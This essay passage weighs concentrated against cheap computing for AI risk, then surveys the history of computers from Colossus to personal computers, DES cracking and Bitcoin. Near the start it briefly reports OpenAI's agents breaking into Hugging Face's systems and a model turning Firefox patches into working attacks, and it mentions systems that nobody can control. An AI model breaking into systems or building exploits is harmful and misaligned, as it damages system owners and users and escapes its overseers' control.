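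Training over the internet creates another problem for inspectors, because it makes large projects harder to find. INTELLECT-1 as a whole was far above the 16-chip threshold, but its chips were in groups of eight, so an inspector looking for a large cluster would not have found one. Specialised models can also be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Pilz and colleagues note that tools similar to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could help someone design a biological weapon. They add that AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train. One H100 could perform that many operations in a few days.

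Pilz and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the performance effect. The largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so they can warn governments and prepare defences before it spreads. They will also have better models than attackers and more chips to run them on. Governments can oversee a handful of companies far more easily than thousands of small groups, so concentrated computing helps safety, at least for a time.

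Defenders may have little time before a capability spreads. AISI describes the four to seven months before open models catch up as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses. But a published fix can show attackers where the weakness was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

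Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

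Being first helps less where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give biology as an example, since even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. The leaders may also fail to notice what their models can do, or have no commercial reason to build defences. Some defences would need access to private messages or sensitive networks, which people may reasonably refuse to give.

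If the danger is that nobody can control the system, a better model of the same kind offers little protection. The leaders could agree to stop, but falling training costs would still let more developers reach the same capability. With those costs falling five- to tenfold a year, a developer with $10 million could match a $1 billion model two to three years after the leaders built it. A pause might slow the fall in costs, because the leaders do much of the research that makes training cheaper. It would not stop researchers elsewhere, and each improvement they made would give governments more groups to watch.

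## What earlier computers changed while scarce and once cheap

Computers began as secret machines that only a government could own and ended up in most homes. Their history is a rough test of which effects a technology can have while scarce and which come only once it is cheap.

### Ten machines at Bletchley Park

Thomas Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, built Colossus, the first large electronic computer, to attack a German cipher that the British called Tunny. The cipher protected messages between Hitler's high command and his armies. According to *Colossus*, by the historian Jack Copeland, there was one machine in February 1944, seven by the end of that year and ten when Germany surrendered. All ten were at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and served one section of its staff.

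The mathematician William Tutte had found a way to work out how a German operator had set the wheels of the cipher machine. His method compared a message with every stretch of text the wheels could have produced, to find one that agreed in about 55% of places instead of the 50% expected by chance. The counting was simple, but Max Newman, who ran the section, estimated that a single long message could take several hundred years by hand.

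Without Colossus, the codebreakers would have had to rely on a slower machine, Heath Robinson, which took several hours over a message and sometimes gave two answers to the same problem. Newman already had one and had ordered a dozen more. Colossus doubled the codebreakers' output immediately. Without any machine, they would have lost most of the Tunny traffic. Their hand methods relied on operators sending two messages with the same settings, and from December 1943 a new German device made such pairs unreadable.

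The effect of this on the war is harder to judge. In the spring of 1944, decrypted messages confirmed that German planners expected the Allies to invade further north than Normandy. Without the messages, the Allies might still have landed in Normandy, but with less confidence. One famous success came before Colossus. In April 1943, two months before even Heath Robinson was running, the British read a message that let them warn Stalin of the coming attack at Kursk.

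Bletchley Park's managers did not believe that a machine with more than a thousand electronic valves could be reliable, so Flowers began building Colossus without their agreement. He could do this because the head of his own laboratory gave him its full resources. The case is therefore evidence that concentrated computing can be enough, but also that it helps to have more than one organisation able to fund an idea that seems unlikely to work.

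### A bomb too hard to calculate

The American physicist Edward Teller wanted to know whether an atomic bomb could ignite a mass of heavy hydrogen, a design he called the Super. In late 1945, Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb, used ENIAC, a computer at the University of Pennsylvania, to study the question. The US Army had paid for the machine to calculate the paths of shells, but the Super was its first job. According to Fitzpatrick's *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, the memory was so small that the physicists had to leave out several effects and treat the problem in one dimension, and they learned very little.

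The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that doing the calculation by hand would take 100 people four years, and Los Alamos didn't have the people. In 1950, the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and C. J. Everett, tired of waiting for a better computer, worked through a simplified version with slide rules and human assistants. Their results cast doubt on the Super. After a further run on ENIAC, most of the physicists who studied it, though not Teller, were persuaded that the design would not ignite.

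In January 1951 Ulam thought of a different design, which Teller and a colleague developed. The new design was easier to calculate. Its calculations ran on several computers, including one that Los Alamos finished building in the spring of 1952, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that November. Nobody ran a full calculation of the earlier design, the Super, until the late 1960s.

Fitzpatrick thinks the shortage of computing stands out among the many reasons the bomb took more than ten years. If she is right, a few more machines for one laboratory would have sped up its development, and cheap computers for everyone else would have made no difference. But the decisive step was a new idea, which appealed partly because people could work out its consequences with the machines they had.

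### Who bought the largest machines

Computer makers first produced machines in any volume in 1953. The National Academies' *Brief History of Supercomputing* counts twenty of one model and nineteen of another, all delivered to American defence customers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, was the main sponsor of the fastest machines for most of the 1950s. By its own account, the NSA had more than 100 computers covering five acres by 1968, probably the largest collection of advanced computers in the world.

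The weapons laboratories were the other major customers. *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* concludes that their needs did much to define the term "supercomputer". The Computer History Museum's *The Roots of Supercomputing* describes supercomputer builders and buyers as an exclusive club until at least the 1990s. Moravec told Hanson that even the national weather service had to make do with cheaper computers.

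Before computers, American codebreakers relied on punched-card machines, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations*. After the Second World War they also built special devices, but each worked against only one foreign cipher system, so without general-purpose computers they would have needed a new device for each new system. One early computer, ATLAS, which cost nearly $1 million, helped them attack wartime Soviet spy messages. Outsiders can't judge how much the later machines achieved, because the results are mostly secret.

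The weapons laboratories had to either calculate how a bomb would behave or build one and explode it. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and has since relied heavily on supercomputers to check that its warheads would still work. A handful of machines had this large effect, and no number of office computers working separately could have replaced them.

The NSA also wasted money. In the mid-1950s its listening posts were sending it 37 tons of intercepted material a month, and it spent more than $3 million on NOMAD, a computer that could not handle that volume. HARVEST, which IBM built for the agency, cost more and ran more slowly than planned, but the agency used it for fourteen years.

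The National Academies found that in the late 1970s a calculation cost about the same on the Cray-1, the leading supercomputer, as on an Apple II, one of the first successful home computers. A laboratory that bought a Cray-1 was paying for a great deal of computing in one place. A household with an Apple II paid about as much per calculation but could not simulate a nuclear explosion.

The wider economy eventually benefited from these machines. IBM's Stretch, a supercomputer sponsored by the NSA and the Atomic Energy Commission, was a commercial disappointment, but IBM used many of its techniques in later business computers. According to the National Academies, such techniques usually take a generation or two of machines to spread. Software spread too. Livermore wrote a program in the 1970s to simulate underground nuclear tests, and its commercial successor simulates car crashes.

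### Four weather forecasts

In 1922, the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather. Geelhart reports in *Numerical Weather Prediction* that early attempts at a six-hour forecast for two places took at least six weeks by hand, and Richardson's result was badly wrong. He imagined a staff of 64,000 human calculators, according to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*.

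In March 1950 five meteorologists came to Maryland to use the Army's ENIAC computer. In 33 days and nights they produced four one-day forecasts. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, explains that this was possible only because Jule Charney, who led the project, had simplified the equations. The full equations include fast-moving waves that hardly affect the weather, and tracking them would have required very short time steps.

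Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could barely keep up with the weather. Lynch reran the forecasts with reconstructed data to check their accuracy. On a common measure of error, three of the four were no better than assuming that nothing would change. Three of the four were clearly better than that assumption on another measure, which scores how pressure changes from place to place.

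Von Neumann estimated that the same work would have taken one person five years by hand. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 2,500 hours for each of the four forecasts, so about 100 people could have matched ENIAC if they could have divided the work perfectly. A rich government could have hired them, but the forecasts weren't yet good enough to justify it. Two years later, von Neumann's own computer in Princeton produced a forecast in five minutes, which no number of people could have matched by hand.

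In 1954 the civilian weather service, the air force and the navy set up a joint unit to make computer forecasts routinely. Ordinary forecasters began receiving them in 1958, and by 1960 some were better than those made by hand. The country therefore lost little by having so few computers in the 1950s. After that, the benefit reached farmers, pilots and sailors who had never seen a computer, because a forecast is easy to copy. Even in recent years, the National Weather Service has run its models on just two supercomputers.

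### One computer, hundreds of customers

In the 1960s engineers developed time-sharing, which let many people use a large computer that none of them could afford. The machine switches between users so quickly that each seems to be its only user. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the method in November 1961, according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*. MIT's Project MAC system soon had about 400 users, and Time magazine reported that some could send it problems from a typewriter keyboard at home.

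Businesses followed. Time also reported that most small and medium-sized companies still found computers too expensive, and that new systems from General Electric and Control Data could link up to 500 customers to one machine. If that machine cost, say, $1 million a year to run, each of the 500 would pay $2,000. Suppliers hoped to sell computing the way other companies sold gas or electric light. *The Computer Utility and the Community* described such systems serving whole communities, and Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, thought such a service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964.

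Time-sharing was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolete (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008, *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985*). Customers no longer had reason to rent time on a distant computer once they could buy a small one. Shared computing later returned in another form. By 2004, according to the National Academies, the largest clusters of computers belonged to companies that ran web search and similar services, and anyone with a connection could use them for free.

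Computers have therefore never needed to be widely owned to be widely used. Whether people shared a large machine or owned a small one depended on which was cheaper, and that changed twice in forty years. Time-sharing did not transform the economy in its two decades, but its customers had only slow terminals and little software, so this is weak evidence of what shared machines could achieve under better conditions.

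### A computer on every desk

The economist William Nordhaus measured the falling price of computing in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) and found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. The trend broke sharply around the Second World War. Performance improved through every stage of the computer's history, including decades when economists looked for the effects of that improvement and couldn't find them.

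Apple began selling the Apple II in 1977 for about $1,300, and IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981. Langlois (2021), in *Disintermediation*, emphasises entrepreneurs and decentralised learning in the growth of this industry. The spreadsheet is an example of what many small machines made possible. Dan Bricklin, a business student, thought of a program that would recalculate a whole table whenever someone changed one number. His partner, Bob Frankston, wrote much of the program on a time-shared computer at MIT, and after it went on sale in 1979 many people bought an Apple II just to run it. According to census figures, 8% of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51% in 2000.

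In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Part of the explanation was that businesses still had relatively few computers. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of the equipment and buildings American businesses owned, too little to add much to national growth.

Paul David offered another explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half some twenty years later, and the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. In older factories, one steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners at first simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The large savings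 came when they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter factories on one floor. Few owners wanted to make this change while their old buildings were still usable.

The motors were spread across thousands of workshops but ran on electricity from central stations. If David's comparison holds for computing, the delay came from reorganising workplaces and would have occurred whether firms owned their computing or bought it from a utility. David warned against taking the comparison too literally.

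American productivity growth picked up after 1995. The economists Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2000 that output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s and 2.6% in the second half. They attributed nearly half a percentage point of the increase to businesses using more computers, software and communications equipment, and about a quarter of a point to improvements in making computers and chips, which together make up about two-thirds of the increase. Robert Gordon was more sceptical and argued that the lasting gains were mostly in the manufacture of durable goods, especially computers themselves. By the mid-2000s, growth had fallen back to roughly its earlier rate.

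How long the economy waited depends on the starting point.

| Starting point | Productivity gains visible | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First central power stations, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| First computers made in volume, 1953 | After 1995 | 42 years |
| First microprocessor, 1971 | After 1995 | 24 years |
| Apple II, 1977 | After 1995 | 18 years |
| IBM personal computer, 1981 | After 1995 | 14 years |

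These dates are evidence against any theory in which a particular price sets off the change. A computer had cost about $1,300 for 18 years before the national figures changed. Low prices were probably necessary, since firms would not otherwise have put a machine on every desk, but they were far from sufficient.

### A broken cipher and a digital currency

Some uses of computing have spread from a few users to many, or narrowed from many to a few. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that banks and other businesses then used for decades. Its key was 56 binary digits long, which allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Anyone who could try them all could read the messages it encrypted.

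The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in the same year that a machine with a million special chips could do this for about $20 million. They suspected that the NSA could afford one, but it is still not publicly known whether the agency built it. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a working machine in 1998 to prove that the cipher was unsafe. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours.

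| Machine | Year | Cost | Average time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's proposal | 1977 | $20 million | About half a day |
| Wiener's design | 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours |
| The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine | 1998 | Under $250,000 | About 4.5 days |

It took 21 years for a capability that only a state could have afforded to reach a charity. The charity's machine was slower than the one Diffie and Hellman had proposed. It could find about 80 keys a year, too few to read a country's bank traffic. But after 1998 nobody could go on claiming that DES was safe, and the US government approved a stronger replacement in 2001.

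By contrast, the computing behind Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in January 2009, started out widespread and became concentrated. Computers on its network compete to guess a number that satisfies a rule, and the winner receives new coins. At first an ordinary home computer could win. Users turned to graphics cards in 2010, and by 2013 companies were selling chips that could only make these guesses. Most of the guessing soon moved to warehouses full of these chips, usually where electricity was cheap.

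A home computer of the same speed became less likely to win as the Bitcoin network grew, because the rules lower each guess's chance of winning to keep wins about ten minutes apart. In mid-2024 the network was making around 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> guesses a second. A home computer making 10 million a second would have needed more than a billion years, on average, to win once.

DES encryption keys stayed the same length while computing got cheaper, so anyone who waited long enough could afford to find one. In Bitcoin mining, however, owners of specialised plants kept raising the amount of computing that everyone else needed to compete.

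### Where few machines were enough

Computers had military and scientific effects while there were only a few of them, and affected the whole economy once there were many. Codebreaking and weapons research need only a few users. National productivity, however, is an average over millions of workplaces, so it rises noticeably only when a large share of them change how they work.

Weather forecasting and web search are partial exceptions, since a few machines served an enormous public. In both, people could use the result without changing much about their own work. A fisherman who had always listened to the forecast got a better one. But an office that bought computers had to retrain its staff, move its records and decide which jobs it no longer needed. The number of people who have to reorganise their work may therefore predict the delay better than the number of machines does.

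Moravec's comparison of a machine's cost with a wage fits the office computer reasonably well, because an employer could usually have paid a clerk instead. Buyers of the scarce machines were more like those Good had in mind, who would pay for results that no person could supply. In February 1944, Good and Donald Michie, a fellow codebreaker, found a new way to use Colossus against the Tunny cipher. Good published his account of the ultraintelligent machine in 1965.

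### How far the comparison can go

None of these computers designed its own successor unaided, though engineers have long used computers to lay out chips. Seymour Cray, who designed the Cray-1, reportedly said that Apple had bought a Cray to design its next Macintosh, and that he was using a Macintosh to design the next Cray. But people still decided what to build and found out why it didn't work, so a scarce computer could improve a bomb or a forecast without making the next computer arrive much sooner.

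A scarce machine that could do AI research might shorten both of the delays in this history. It could lower the price of computing faster than people did, so widespread use would follow sooner. It might also do some of the reorganising, such as converting a firm's records or rewriting its software. Then forty years, or even fourteen, would be a poor forecast. Other parts of the delay would remain, since the factory owners in David's example were waiting for their buildings to wear out, and a more capable motor would not have made that happen sooner.

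The cases are also few, and historians remember them because they turned out to matter. In the 1980s Japan funded a large project, the Fifth Generation, to build computers for artificial intelligence. The National Academies judges that it ultimately posed little threat to American companies. The United States responded by funding dozens of experiments with machines made of many processors. Most of the new companies went bankrupt or were sold, although their engineers took what they had learned to the surviving companies. Concentrated computing would look less impressive if the list included every NOMAD and every failed supercomputer. Cheap computing would also look less impressive in a full list, since most of the programs people wrote for home computers changed nothing.

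Secrecy distorts the record further. The British government kept the existence of Colossus secret until the 1970s, and the *General Report on Tunny* (1945), by Good, Michie and Timms, remained classified until 2000. The NSA waited forty years to release Snyder's *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (1964), and parts of its shorter account of its own computers are still blacked out. Sources even disagree about where the first Cray-1 went. The National Academies says it went to Los Alamos, while the NSA says it bought the first one itself.

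Published lists of the fastest computers have the same gap, because makers that sell mainly to secret customers may not report their sales, but productivity appears in official statistics every quarter. Historians are therefore likely to miss some of what scarce machines did, and to learn of the rest decades late. Someone writing this history in 1965, for example, would have known about the hydrogen bomb and the weather forecasts but not about Colossus, which was still secret. However, agencies also choose what to release, and they have more reason to publicise a broken cipher than a computer that never worked.
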